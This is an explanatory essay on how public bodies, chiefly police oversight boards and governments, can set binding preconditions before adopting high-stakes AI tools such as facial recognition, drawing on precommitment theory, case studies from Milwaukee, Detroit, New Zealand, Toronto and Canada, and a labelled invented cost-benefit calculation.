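# Setting conditions before a public body adopts high-stakes AI

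## What it means to set conditions before deciding to adopt

A public body can set conditions for using an AI tool before it decides whether to use it. The practice is found in policing, medicine and defence, and in government-wide rules. It matters most for high-stakes AI, meaning AI whose output can seriously affect a person's rights, liberty, health or life. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, similarly counts a police AI system as high-risk if it poses a substantial risk to civil rights or liberties, or makes a person more likely to come into contact with the criminal legal system.

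In a hypothetical case, a vendor offers a city police force software that matches faces in camera footage against the force's booking photographs. Detectives want it and the price is low. The civilian board that oversees the force could approve the tool now and leave the chief to write rules over the following year. Or it could first write down how accurate any such tool must be, which crimes would justify a search and who would check the matches, and consider the offer only after that. The force may end up using the same software either way, but a board that wrote its rules first can turn down an inaccurate tool without reversing an earlier decision.

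Milwaukee's police brought their oversight board a similar offer in April 2025. The company Biometrica would supply face-matching software in exchange for 2.5 million booking photos. It then emerged that the police had for years been asking other forces to run searches for them, with no internal procedures for doing so (Morales and Gutierrez, *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee*, 2026).

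Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition software with the vendor Data Works Plus in 2017, and they had used the software for almost two years when staff of the Board of Police Commissioners reviewed a policy for it. By then, the rules had to fit a product the police had already bought. Hicks and White's *Memorandum on Policy Recommendations for Facial Recognition* (2019) included the vendor's name among the terms that the policy should define.

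### Where a condition can still stop a tool

Adoption is the decision to put a tool into regular use. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) instead defines it as an organisation's choice to procure and deploy a tool. Buying and using are worth separating because a body can do either without the other. Milwaukee's police, for example, had used face matching in 18 investigations without buying anything. There are roughly five stages between a vendor's first call and routine use, though their order can vary.

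| Stage | What the body has committed by then | What a condition can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Interest: staff hear a pitch or sign a letter of intent | Some staff time | Rule the tool out before anyone depends on it |
| Pilot: staff try the tool for a limited period | Training, data, a relationship with the vendor | End the trial, or block the step to purchase |
| Purchase: the body signs a contract | Money, for a fixed term | Block the signature; afterwards, only an exit clause helps |
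| First use: staff rely on the tool in real cases | Changed routines, cases built on the output | Narrow or suspend the use; stopping now means withdrawal |
| Expansion: new users, purposes or functions | All of the above | Block the new use while the old one carries on |

A public body can refuse an AI system with very little difficulty while it is still only considering adoption. The Milwaukee County sheriff told an advisory board in February 2026 that she had signed a letter of intent with Biometrica, and her office dropped the plan within weeks.

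A pilot leaves a public body free to stop only if someone has written down how the pilot ends. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a proposal for governing AI in public space, includes a checkpoint after every phase. The city limits the pilot to approved uses and continues it only after a report on errors and on compliance with a list of disallowed uses. American police pilots often have no such checkpoint. Nott's *The “Free Trial” Police State* describes how vendors offer free trials of drones and licence plate readers, which often avoid the hearings and council votes that a paid contract would need because they count as tests. In Denver, campaigners demanded that the city switch off its plate readers. The writer Beryl Lipton saw this as a reminder that residents often have to fight to shut down a system that began as a pilot or a time-limited contract, as well as block its renewal.

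Many public bodies check AI tools when they buy them, through processes better suited to goods such as school buses. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 19 employees in seven US cities. These cities had to sign a contract before they could access a vendor's paywalled system. A city that wants to see a tool pass a test on its own data therefore needs either a pilot or a clause that lets it leave the contract afterwards. Checks that apply only during procurement can also miss cheap tools, because staff in some of the cities could buy anything below a cost threshold with a government purchasing card. Free and donated tools also fell below that threshold.

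A council vote does not help much when members do not know what they are voting on. Crump recounts in *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement* (2016) that Seattle's council approved police drones, but its members found out that the city owned them two years later, when the drones appeared on a committee table.

A new use of an AI system needs new permission, even if the first use seemed to settle the question. Hicks and White recommended that Detroit's police seek the board's approval for any change to the policy, including new functions. A board that missed the purchase can then at least refuse new uses.

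### Why refusal gets harder

*Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance* (Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes the formal decision to build a railway, when parliament votes, from the "real" decision, the earlier moment when the parties commit themselves. Its main example is the Betuweroute, a Dutch freight line of about 160 kilometres. The line entered a government plan in 1990, officially only as an indication. The government then made agreements with Germany about the connection, and nobody fully examined the alternative of moving more freight by inland waterway. Parliament's lower chamber approved the line in 1994, and a later reconsideration did not change that decision.

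In their account, several pressures combine to keep a project going. Money and time already spent make it harder to quit, because quitting turns them into a certain loss while continuing leaves some chance of success. People who defended the project in public would have to admit a mistake if it were stopped. Agreements with outside parties accumulate, and alternatives that nobody has studied no longer seem like real options.

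The same pressures also occur in AI. Detroit's council approved $1 million for the face-matching software, according to Audacy's *Detroit police board approves facial recognition policy*, and the city's crime centre came to have 80 employees trained to use it, according to BridgeDetroit's *10 things Detroiters should know about DPD's facial recognition policy*. Contracts add to the pressure. Johnson and colleagues found that cities often did not renegotiate them, and that several employees regretted the terms only after harms had surfaced. A software subscription is far smaller than a railway, and a city can let it lapse, so the comparison supports the direction of the effect but gives little evidence of its size.

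Milwaukee offers a rough test because the same commission considered two police tools in the same year. The police had only borrowed face matching, and they gave it up the day after a hostile hearing in February 2026. They already had 31 licence plate readers under contract from the company Flock. In November the commission spent nearly two hours on a resolution that only recommended the police stop using the readers, then postponed the vote (Focal News, *Milwaukee Fire and Police Commission stalls vote on license plate reader ban*, 2026). The two tools differ in other ways, including how strongly people object to them, so the contract can't explain the whole difference in outcome.

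Organisations do drop AI tools after deployment. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, examined 91 publicly documented cases of abandoned AI systems. In 85% of them the organisation gave up the system after deployment, in 5% at the proposal stage and in another 5% during a pilot. These figures probably understate early refusals, because the cases come from a database of AI incidents, and a tool that a board turns down before deployment rarely becomes an incident. When Chappidi and Singh surveyed practitioners instead, many of the 12 abandoned projects they heard about had run into trouble before deployment. Few respondents had any formal process for deciding whether to proceed.

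Late refusal also tends to follow harm, or at least alarm about it. Ethical concerns played a part in 81 of the 91 cases. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) covers 40 systems that organisations abandoned because of actual or potential harm. It describes campaigns that start with the discovery of a problem and move through publicity and dialogue to a decision. Setting conditions early is meant to let a public body refuse a system without such a campaign. Even an early refusal may not last, since Chappidi and Singh found that abandoned systems often return in another place or under a new board.

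### Preconditions, conditions of use, bans and moratoria

A precondition is a requirement that must be met before anyone may use the tool, while a condition of use is a rule on how people may use it once the body has adopted it. The same worry can lead to either. A board that fears false matches can set a precondition that the software stay below a stated error rate in a test before first use, and reject the tool if it fails. The board can also require a trained examiner to check every match, but this is a condition of use and can't keep the tool from being adopted.

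Detroit's memorandum mostly sets conditions of use. A match would not by itself justify an arrest. Two examiners and a supervisor would each record whether they agreed with it. The police could not use the software for immigration enforcement, or for live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people in real time. An annual report would cover whether the technology had proved useful to the department. That is a sensible question, and under a precondition Detroit would have asked the vendor about it in 2017, before deciding to adopt the software.

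A ban differs from both because the tool stays prohibited whatever its test results. Some Wisconsin communities have banned license plate readers, as Morales noted in *Why haven't Milwaukee leaders taken action on Flock cameras?* (2026). A moratorium stops use for a period or until some event. If it lasts until a tool meets stated requirements, it is a way of enforcing preconditions.

Milwaukee's halt on face matching is harder to classify. The police called it a moratorium, and in the same statement announced a directive "banning" the technology. They promised not to use it until they had worked out a formal policy with the city's elected leaders, the commission and the public. This promise resembles a precondition but has almost no content, because any finished policy would satisfy it, however loose.

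Statements of principle are even further from being conditions. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) picked out 16 sets of guidelines that dealt with the public sector from the 172 sets of AI ethics guidelines collected by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group. The study's coding scheme separated goals, such as avoiding discrimination, from required actions, such as monitoring. A goal sets no definite point at which someone has failed to meet it. A required action is closer to a condition because an inspector can check whether it happened, but someone must also have the authority to say no if it did not.

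### What makes a condition binding

A condition is binding if the adopting body cannot drop it on its own authority, or if breaching it has a legal or practical consequence. Precommitment means restricting one's own later choices because one expects pressure or temptation. It depends on binding conditions, because a promise restricts very little if whoever made it can cancel it.

By that standard, Milwaukee's directive binds officers but not the police department, since the chief who issued it can withdraw it. The commission and the city council have stronger powers. Act 12, a 2023 state law, took away the commission's power to make police policy but left it able to issue directives to the chief. Three commissioners openly discussed issuing one the night before the halt, as Jannene reported in *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2026). The council can amend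 a police procedure by a two-thirds vote, but only once the procedure exists, so it cannot amend rules that the department has not written down. The chief told the commission he was "slow walking" the policy to hear more views, but in the meantime officers had kept borrowing the technology on verbal instructions.

It also matters whom a condition binds. San Francisco's police keep plate-reader photos longer than other Bay Area cities do, and say a 2023 ordinance leaves them no choice. The city's supervisors approved that ordinance and can change it, as Solinsky Duryea pointed out in *Mayor’s ‘strong’ policies leave police with Flock photos longer* (2026), so it constrains the police but not the supervisors. The long retention period also shows that a binding rule isn't necessarily strict.

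The other way to make conditions binding is to attach consequences to breaking them. The AI Now Institute's *Attach Strong Conditions to Government Procurement of AI Technology* calls on local governments to set legally enforceable conditions that give grounds to reject or void a contract. Detroit's memorandum applied to officers rather than vendors, and an officer who broke the policy could lose access, face discipline or be referred to a prosecutor. Statutes, contracts and funding rules can all impose such consequences, but each has different weaknesses.

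### Constraint and legitimation

Early conditions may limit what a public body later adopts, or they may mainly make adoption easier to defend. The body's decisions can show which effect the conditions have, but a long rulebook is not evidence of either. Conditions constrain if they cause the body to refuse, delay, narrow or withdraw some tools. They legitimise if they make adoption more likely without doing any of that.

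A stop or delay counts here only if the conditions caused it. Milwaukee's police stopped using face matching in February 2026 because of public pressure, when there were no written conditions. The period since then fits better. Blake reported in *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers* (2026) that the police were still not using the technology in September and said they were waiting because the policy was unfinished. That counts as a delay, although the police imposed it on themselves.

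One set of conditions can also both narrow a system's use and legitimate it. Detroit's board approved its policy by eight votes to three in September 2019, as Cwiek reported in *Detroit police commissioners approve facial recognition policy* (2019). The policy narrowed use by confining searches to still images of people suspected of violent crime or home invasion and by barring live scanning, which an earlier draft had allowed during a major threat such as a terrorist attack. But the same vote formally approved software that had been running since 2017 and had drawn months of protest. When wrongful arrests later came to light, the mayor, the police chief and the county prosecutor resisted calls for a ban. Nobody can observe what Detroit would have done without the policy, so measuring legitimation requires comparisons across places or over time.

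British ministers openly want a new law to both constrain and legitimise police use of biometrics. They promise clear limits on police discretion in *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (Home Office, 2025), but also complain that current law does not give the police "sufficient confidence" to use facial recognition "at significantly greater scale". If the new law prevents some uses while total use grows, it will have done both. It would be worse if use grew under limits that stopped nothing. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, warned against copying the European Union's AI Act for that reason in its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, calling the Act's safeguards vague at best and often easy to get around.

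## Whether to commit early: the arguments and a worked calculation

Most arguments for committing early come from writing about other subjects, such as constitutions, flood defences and forests. Their reasons are quite different, and a reason that holds for one public body may not hold for another.

### Binding oneself and binding others

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He orders his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he begs for release. Jon Elster used the story to analyse precommitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (Kis, 2009) explains why the plan is rational. Ulysses knows that he is thinking clearly now and won't be later, so he has good reason to trust his present judgement over his future one. He also stays in control while tied up, because the crew carry out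 his exact instruction and decide nothing themselves.

A police board can be in a similar position. In a quiet year, its members can think carefully about how many false matches to accept. In the week after a notorious murder, when the chief is promising that a new tool will find the killer, they might accept almost any number. Having fewer options can help someone who expects to choose badly, though it is normally a disadvantage, as Elster grants in *Ulysses Revisited*.

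Elster later doubted that this describes politics. The historian Jens Arup Seip had objected that "in politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster (2000), in *Preface and Acknowledgments*, calls the remark too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitutions are mainly acts of self-binding. He points out that Ulysses also constrained others, by putting wax in the rowers' ears.

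Seip's remark fits most conditions on AI. A council that limits its police force's use of AI is binding someone else, so it can justify the limit by its authority over the police, but not as self-control. But council members may have motives of their own, and the police will look for ways around the rule.

The crew are also in an awkward position, because the same man gives them two contradictory orders. In *Ulysses Unbound*, a lecture on the politics of self-binding, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. An official has the same problem if she hears in March that no tool may skip the accuracy test and in October that this one may. Spinoza described one answer, which Elster quotes in his book on constraints, also called *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). Kings told their judges in advance to disregard any royal command that broke established law. A condition can likewise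 state who may suspend it and how, so that the official knows which order to follow.

### Why other people must believe the commitment

Precommitment can help even a body with perfect self-control if other people act on what they expect it to do. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling recalls realizing in graduate school that a bargainer who cannot give way may get better terms than one who can. If a city's purchasing officer has no power to sign a contract without an exit clause, for example, the vendor must offer the clause or lose the sale. The tactic fails if the vendor doubts the restriction or cares little about the sale, so a small city that binds itself firmly could end up without a supplier.

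Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found a related problem in government policy. In their example, a government does not want houses on a flood plain, but if people build there anyway, levees become worth their cost. People foresee this, so they build, and army engineers then put up the levees. The government makes the best choice at each moment and still ends up worse off than if it had banned the houses. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that was best in advance is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out.

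The mathematics is short. In the two-period version, the government makes decisions π₁ and π₂, and the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂. People look ahead, so x₁ depends partly on the π₂ they expect. By the time the government chooses π₂, however, x₁ has already happened. A government that does what is best at that moment leaves out this term, where S is social welfare:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

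The first factor measures how much the expected policy changes people's early behaviour. The bracket measures how much that behaviour matters, both directly and through later decisions. If either is zero, deciding case by case does no harm.

For AI, the early movers are vendors and the agency's own staff. Suppose a city says it will reject any face-matching tool that makes too many errors. Once detectives have built cases on the tool, waiving the rule may look better than enforcing it. A vendor who expects the waiver has less reason to fix the errors, and the police have less reason to wait for permission. Events in Detroit followed roughly this sequence, though that doesn't prove the police were counting on approval. The argument is weaker for vendors than for police, because a vendor with hundreds of customers is unlikely to redesign a product over one city's rule, which puts the first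 factor in the formula close to zero.

Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem does not come from stupid, wicked or short-sighted officials, so appointing better ones would not solve it. They recommend rules simple enough that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in an emergency. They suggest, for example, that Congress pass economic rules that take effect only after two years. Such a rule can still be flexible. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can prescribe different responses to different circumstances, as long as those responses are set in advance.

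### Committing before the facts are known

All of this assumes that the body knows what rule it wants. In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic reason to doubt that: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted by Evgeny Morozov in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time people can see the need, change has become slow and expensive. This problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, supports acting early, because change is easier then, but it also implies that early rules will often address the wrong harm.

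Collingridge proposed ways out of the dilemma, though Genus and Stirling find in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later writers have cited it much more than they have engaged with his arguments. He advised keeping several technical options available and preferring technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct. Where nobody knows in advance what it would cost to remedy a mistaken decision, which he called the "control cost", he favoured options with low fixed costs, so that less money is lost if the decision proves wrong. He regarded long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure as warning signs.

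An AI subscription looks good on most of these measures, but staff can still come to depend on it. A board could therefore require that the contract be short, that the city get its data back, and that staff keep practising the old procedure. The board can set these conditions while knowing almost nothing about the tool's harms, which avoids much of the dilemma.

Economists have also put a value on waiting. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty can lower the net benefit of an activity with environmental costs enough to justify some restriction. Dasgupta (2017), in *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics*, restates their model with a forest that its owner could clear for mining either now or later. By the later date, the owner will know whether clearing is harmful or beneficial.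 If clearing were reversible, the owner should clear now whenever the immediate benefit is above zero. If it is irreversible, the owner should clear now only if the immediate benefit exceeds the probability that clearing proves harmful multiplied by the resulting loss, discounted to the present.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that clearing will eventually either lose 8 or gain 10, with even chances and no discounting. The average is a gain of 1, but the owner should clear now only if the immediate benefit is above 4, because clearing now gives up the chance to avoid the loss of 8. This holds even if the owner is not averse to risk. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, made a parallel argument in the same year and called the result the "irreversibility effect", meaning that someone who expects to learn more should keep more options open today.

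How much of this applies to AI depends on what a city cannot undo. Although a city can cancel a subscription, it cannot undo a wrongful arrest and may never recover booking photos that a company has copied.

Waiting also gains nothing if the missing information cannot be obtained, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, warns. The chapter cites research on Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as what the forest was worth to the rest of the world. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* examines the case where only an irreversible commitment yields the information, such as releasing genetically modified organisms. The argument for holding back can then disappear. Some facts about a police tool, including whether tired officers really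 check its matches, also emerge only once it is in use. A small pilot can reveal them with less at stake than full adoption, if the body can still stop afterwards.

### An invented example

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how these considerations interact. The units could be millions of dollars or any other common measure of good and harm.

A city is considering a tool that is good with probability p = 0.6 and bad with probability 0.4. A good tool brings a benefit of B = 10, and a bad one a loss of L = 15. If the city adopts the tool immediately, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0. Never adopting it is also worth 0, so on these figures the city has no reason to prefer either option.

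The city could instead set conditions and test the tool against them. Testing and delay cost c = 2, whatever the result. Suppose for now that every good tool passes. Let q be the chance that the city adopts a bad tool despite the conditions. The expected value is then

pB − q(1 − p)L − c = 6 − 6q − 2 = 4 − 6q

If the conditions stop every bad tool, q is 0 and they are worth 4. They break even at q = 2/3, and above that the city would do better without them. At q = 1 they stop no bad tools, and the city is worse off by 2.

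Real tests also reject some good tools. If the test wrongly rejects 20% of them, the expected benefit falls from 6 to 4.8 and the value of setting conditions becomes 2.8 − 6q. The break-even value of q drops to about 0.47.

| Chance q that a bad tool gets through | Value if every good tool passes | Value if the test rejects 20% of good tools |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
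| 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| 0.8 | −0.8 | −2.0 |
| 1 | −2.0 | −3.2 |

A bad tool can get through in two ways. The test may miss the fault, or the city may see the failure and adopt the tool anyway, for example through a waiver, which is official permission to use a tool without meeting a stated condition. Suppose the test misses 20% of bad tools and the city overrides 30% of the failures it does catch. Then q = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44, and the conditions are still just worth having, even with the wrongful rejections. If the city overrides 60% of failures, q rises to 0.68 and the conditions lose money even if no good tool fails. The test itself is equally accurate in both cases. (An override could also rescue a good tool that failed by mistake, which this sum ignores.)

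The same figures show how legitimation can do damage. Without conditions, public opposition might have kept the tool out, an outcome worth 0. If the conditions calm that opposition but stop few bad tools, the city can end up worse off. At q = 0.9, with every good tool passing, the outcome is worth −1.4.

The results depend heavily on the initial chance that the tool is good. If that chance is 80%, immediate adoption is worth 5, and conditions beat it only if q is below a third. If the chance is 30%, never adopting is better than adopting immediately, and conditions beat never adopting only if q is below about 0.1. Conditions leave the most room for error when the city can't tell whether to adopt.

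Reversibility matters just as much. Suppose the city could spot a bad tool in use and withdraw it after losing 5 instead of 15. Immediate adoption would then be worth 6 − 2 = 4, which is the most that testing before adoption could achieve, even with flawless conditions. This illustrates Collingridge's case for correctable technology, but the result depends on the city actually withdrawing the tool.

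### Binding later majorities

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects to using Ulysses to defend constitutional limits on elected legislatures. As Kis reports the argument, Ulysses is one man who is first lucid and then bewitched, while a political community always contains people who disagree in good faith. A later majority that rejects an earlier rule may hold a different view, and nobody has grounds for treating the earlier view as the community's true one. Judges also differ from the crew, because they have to interpret abstract principles and so make decisions of their own. In *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*, González-Ricoy (2013) discusses Waldron's further point that a democratic vote for a constraint does not make the constraint democratic, since people can vote for undemocratic things.

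In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), Stephen Holmes asked how a framework ratified two centuries ago can have such power over people now. His answer, in Kis's summary, is that a group must settle on some procedure before it can decide anything. Waldron replies that choosing a procedure is different from precommitment, because it doesn't rule out any particular decision. Kis argues that some procedures are more likely than others to produce correct decisions, so sensible people can bind themselves to a better one without assuming their successors will be irrational.

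Kis's defence works well for a rule requiring the council to see test results before it votes on a tool. Councillors who disagree about surveillance can all want to know the tool's error rate, and the rule leaves the final choice to them. The defence gives much weaker support to a permanent ban, because a ban takes that choice away.

Waldron's objection has little force when an elected council restricts its own police department, because the department has no majority of its own to override. It does apply when an outgoing council makes a rule that its successor can repeal only by a supermajority. It can also count against the police. In Milwaukee, amending a police procedure takes a two-thirds vote, so a procedure can survive even when most council members oppose it.

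A revisable procedure addresses most of the remaining concerns. Waldron himself suggests that a delaying procedure could deal with panic and temptation while leaving majority rule intact. A council could let any later majority repeal its conditions after public notice and a wait of, say, three months. This would prevent a hasty repeal in the week after the murder but still allow one after a lasting change of opinion, as it should on Waldron's view.

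### Rules written in ignorance or overtaken by change

Early rules can be badly aimed from the start or go out of date. Waldron (2006) describes how courts become preoccupied with old constitutional wording and give little space to the moral question before them. Omissions in the text can also distort their reasoning. A police policy written for facial recognition could cause similar problems. If a vendor offers software that tracks people by their clothing or walk, lawyers may argue over whether it counts as "facial recognition" when the public's worry is being followed.

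Xavier (2026) argues in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that governments face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench weak measures and waiting may leave people exposed to harm. Because capabilities now improve in several ways, including through further training and more computation at the time of use, a single set of rules can soon become outdated. Xavier proposes setting triggers in advance, so that a given pattern of incidents automatically leads to stricter access, independent review or suspension. Officials would also review the rules on a fixed cycle, such as every three or six months. The paper does not test whether this framework works.

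Rapid change also makes a one-off approval unreliable, so it is no reason to skip conditions. A vendor's update can substantially change a tool between passing in January and being used in June. In the example, that raises q even if nobody overrides anything.

A body can make its rules last longer by writing them about outcomes instead of technology. A limit of one wrongful stop per thousand matches applies to any product, including future ones, while a rule that names an algorithm becomes obsolete when the vendor replaces it. But wrongful stops only happen once officers are using the tool. Before then, the body has to rely on a test that predicts them, and choosing the pass mark is a separate problem. Outcome rules also don't address objections unrelated to error. Someone who doesn't want the police to identify everyone at a protest would still object if the tool were perfectly accurate,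 so a rule that addresses this objection has to name the use it forbids.

Regular revision has a drawback too, as Kydland and Prescott's flood plain case suggests. If vendors and police expect the city to relax a rule whenever it becomes inconvenient, they will act as if the rule were already gone. In the invented example, correcting the conditions so that no good tool fails adds 1.2, but each rise of 0.1 in q subtracts 0.6. Easier revision is therefore worthwhile only if it raises q by less than 0.2. One compromise is to let officials tighten a rule immediately but make them wait before loosening it.

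An expiry date can help or hurt, depending on whether it applies to the condition or to the permission to use the tool. If the condition lapses after three years unless the council renews it, a police force that dislikes it only has to wait. If the permission lapses instead, use stops unless the force returns with results and the council renews it. Renewal may still become a formality once detectives depend on the tool.

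### The harm of delaying a useful tool

Supporters of a tool can also argue from irreversibility. If the police find a missing child too late, that loss is as final as a wrongful arrest. The OECD chapter makes the same point about global warming, where postponing action avoids unrecoverable costs but allows irreversible damage. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that the idea is poorly defined, since time runs one way and any loss is in a sense irreversible. A board therefore has to compare how large and how likely the losses are, and can't settle the matter by calling one side's loss irreversible.

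In the example, c includes delay. When c is 2 and every good tool passes, the conditions break even at q = 2/3. If c is 4, they break even at q = 1/3, and if c is 6, even flawless conditions have no net benefit. Delay does no harm if the tool is bad, so its expected harm is smaller than the harm from delaying a good tool. For a hospital tool that detects a fatal illness, the expected harm from delay could still outweigh the benefit of testing.

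The body can often reduce the delay without dropping the test. It can set a deadline for its own decision, so that a slow committee doesn't in effect ban the tool. It can also run the tool on old cases, or on current ones without letting anyone act on the output. Writing the rules before any vendor approaches the body also saves time, because the vendor can prepare the evidence in advance.

The people who gain from speed are often not the people who suffer from mistakes, and a single total doesn't show this. Two councillors might accept the same estimates of accuracy and still disagree about how bad a wrongful arrest is. If L is 10 instead of 15, immediate adoption is worth 2, and conditions beat it only if q is below one half. If L is 30, the best alternative to conditions is never adopting, and conditions beat it only if q is below a third. Both councillors could support the same conditions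 only if they expect the city to enforce them most of the time.

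## Choosing who sets the conditions and what makes them binding

Testing a tool achieves little if the city often overrides failed results, and how often it does so depends partly on who has to agree to the override. A police chief who wrote the accuracy rule can drop it with an email, but if a parliament wrote it, the chief has to persuade the parliament in public, which may take a year.

The table compares six instruments, roughly from weakest to strongest.

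| Instrument | Who writes it | Who can undo it, and how fast | Who can enforce it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics advice | A committee or professional body | The chief, at once, by not following it | Nobody | Embarrassment, if the advice is public |
| Internal policy | The force's own managers | The same managers, at one meeting | Senior officers | Discipline, if managers want it |
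| Oversight board's policy | A civilian board | The board, by a vote | The board, through its authority over the chief | An order to stop, or consequences for the chief |
| Executive directive | A central ministry or cabinet committee | Its author, within months or faster | The same ministry or committee | Administrative measures against the department |
| Contract term | Buyer and vendor | Both by agreement; the buyer alone by not enforcing it | Either party, in court if necessary | Withheld payment, damages or termination |
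| Statute | A legislature | The legislature, in months or years | Regulators and courts | Fines or court orders, if the statute provides them |

The ranking can mislead because a rule that is hard to repeal can be very easy to satisfy. For example, a statute may require only that a body fill in a form. Rules of every kind also go unenforced. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries and found evidence of implementation in only 55% of the cases where a government had an active framework. Fewer than one in five governments require disclosure of their own algorithmic systems, so outsiders often cannot check whether the rules are being followed.

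### Advice and internal policy

*Governance* (2025), the College of Policing's guidance for forces in England and Wales, says that no force should deploy AI without some ethical scrutiny. For high-risk tools, the College strongly encourages an independently chaired committee run by the office of the police and crime commissioner, the elected official who oversees the force. But the scrutiny is "advisory" and the chief constable decides whether to deploy, so a chief constable can adopt a tool without breaching the guidance even if the committee opposes it.

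The guidance does create a written record. It says forces should document the committee's advice and how it affected the decision, and inform the commissioner before any deployment. A chief who overrode a written warning will have trouble explaining that decision if the tool later fails. This works best if people can read the warning, but forces need to publish such documents only "where appropriate".

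New Zealand's police have a more demanding procedure, though it is entirely their own. Under their *New Technology Framework* (2021), staff need approval to try out or adopt a new technology, to use an existing tool for a new purpose, or when a vendor's update adds a significant new capability. Staff write a proposal, and a specialist unit assesses it against ten principles, marking each statement under them green, orange or red. A privacy and security group then decides whether to approve the tool, and a senior executive or the full Organisational Capability Governance Group decides whether to endorse that decision. The police expect the process to take about four weeks.

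After a successful trial, the proposal goes through the process again, with the trial results attached, before adoption. American police pilot programs often lack this kind of checkpoint.

A proposal could fail some of the principles, such as the one requiring that no workable alternative would deliver the benefits with less harm. Others require only that staff have considered something, such as a Māori perspective, and almost any proposal can meet that standard by including a paragraph on it. The framework doesn't specify that a red mark stops a proposal, and the senior group may overrule the privacy and security group "at its discretion". A panel of up to six independent experts can give advice, but only on proposals that the police refer to it.

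The Organisational Capability Governance Group also approved the framework, in July 2021. It makes the final decision on both individual tools and the rules for judging them, so it could relax the rules at the same time as it approves a tool. The policy therefore binds the officers who propose tools but not the organisation.

New Zealand's police openly want the policy to reassure people. They write that being clearer about new technology can "help dispel any unfounded concerns", and they list safe innovation among the policy's purposes. The policy is designed to legitimize police use of new technology, though it may also constrain that use. The framework calls for a central record of every proposal, including those the police turn down, and if the police published it, anyone could count the refusals.

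### Boards and ministries

The Toronto Police Services Board, the civilian body that oversees the city's police, adopted an AI policy in February 2022 that sorts tools by risk before the police buy them. The police may not adopt tools in the extreme category, and they need the board's approval for high- and moderate-risk ones. Unlike New Zealand's policy, this one binds the police, because the chief cannot waive it. The board can change the policy by a vote, and because it appoints the chief, it has some leverage over one who ignores the policy. Many American cities go further and give the vote to the elected council through an ordinance.

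The weak point in Toronto's arrangement is how tools are sorted by risk. Police staff make the initial rating, and the board does not vote on tools rated low risk.

Canada's federal government relies on an executive directive, the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2023). It needs no vote in parliament to bind federal departments because the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, issues it. Before launching an automated decision system, a department must complete an impact assessment, a written examination of the system's expected benefits and harms, and publish the results. The 2021 version exempted national security systems (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2021).

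The assessment has about 60 questions, according to the law firm Osler, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels, each with its own safeguards. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains that putting the safeguards in place does not lower the level, which can change only through a new assessment with updated information about the project. Under the government's draft guidance, *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, systems at the lowest level needed no outside approval, those at the middle two needed a government-wide review board, and those at the top level also needed specific authority from the Treasury Board.

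Much less is known about whether departments comply. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited an early newspaper report that only one assessment had been submitted, by the Treasury Board itself. Departments have published more since then. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* found that nearly half of the published assessments covered systems at the immigration department. That department may automate more decisions than others, or other departments may launch systems without assessing them. A list of published assessments doesn't show which explanation is right, because it leaves out systems that were never assessed. Measuring compliance would require a separate inventory of the systems in use.

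The Treasury Board decides what to do if a department ignores the directive, and it can also rewrite the directive. Officials circulated the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in November 2024, and according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, they planned to publish the amended version in late spring 2025. At least one change would have tightened the rules by requiring a department to approve an assessment as well as complete and publish it. American federal agencies work under a similar instrument, a White House memorandum that a new administration can replace.

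### What a contract can add

A policy that covers software updates works only if the public body knows when an update happens. New Zealand's police have to reassess a tool when the vendor adds a significant capability. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* specifies that departments have to do the same after a significant modification, but not after a security patch. A contract can require the vendor to announce each change and to leave new features off until the customer approves them.

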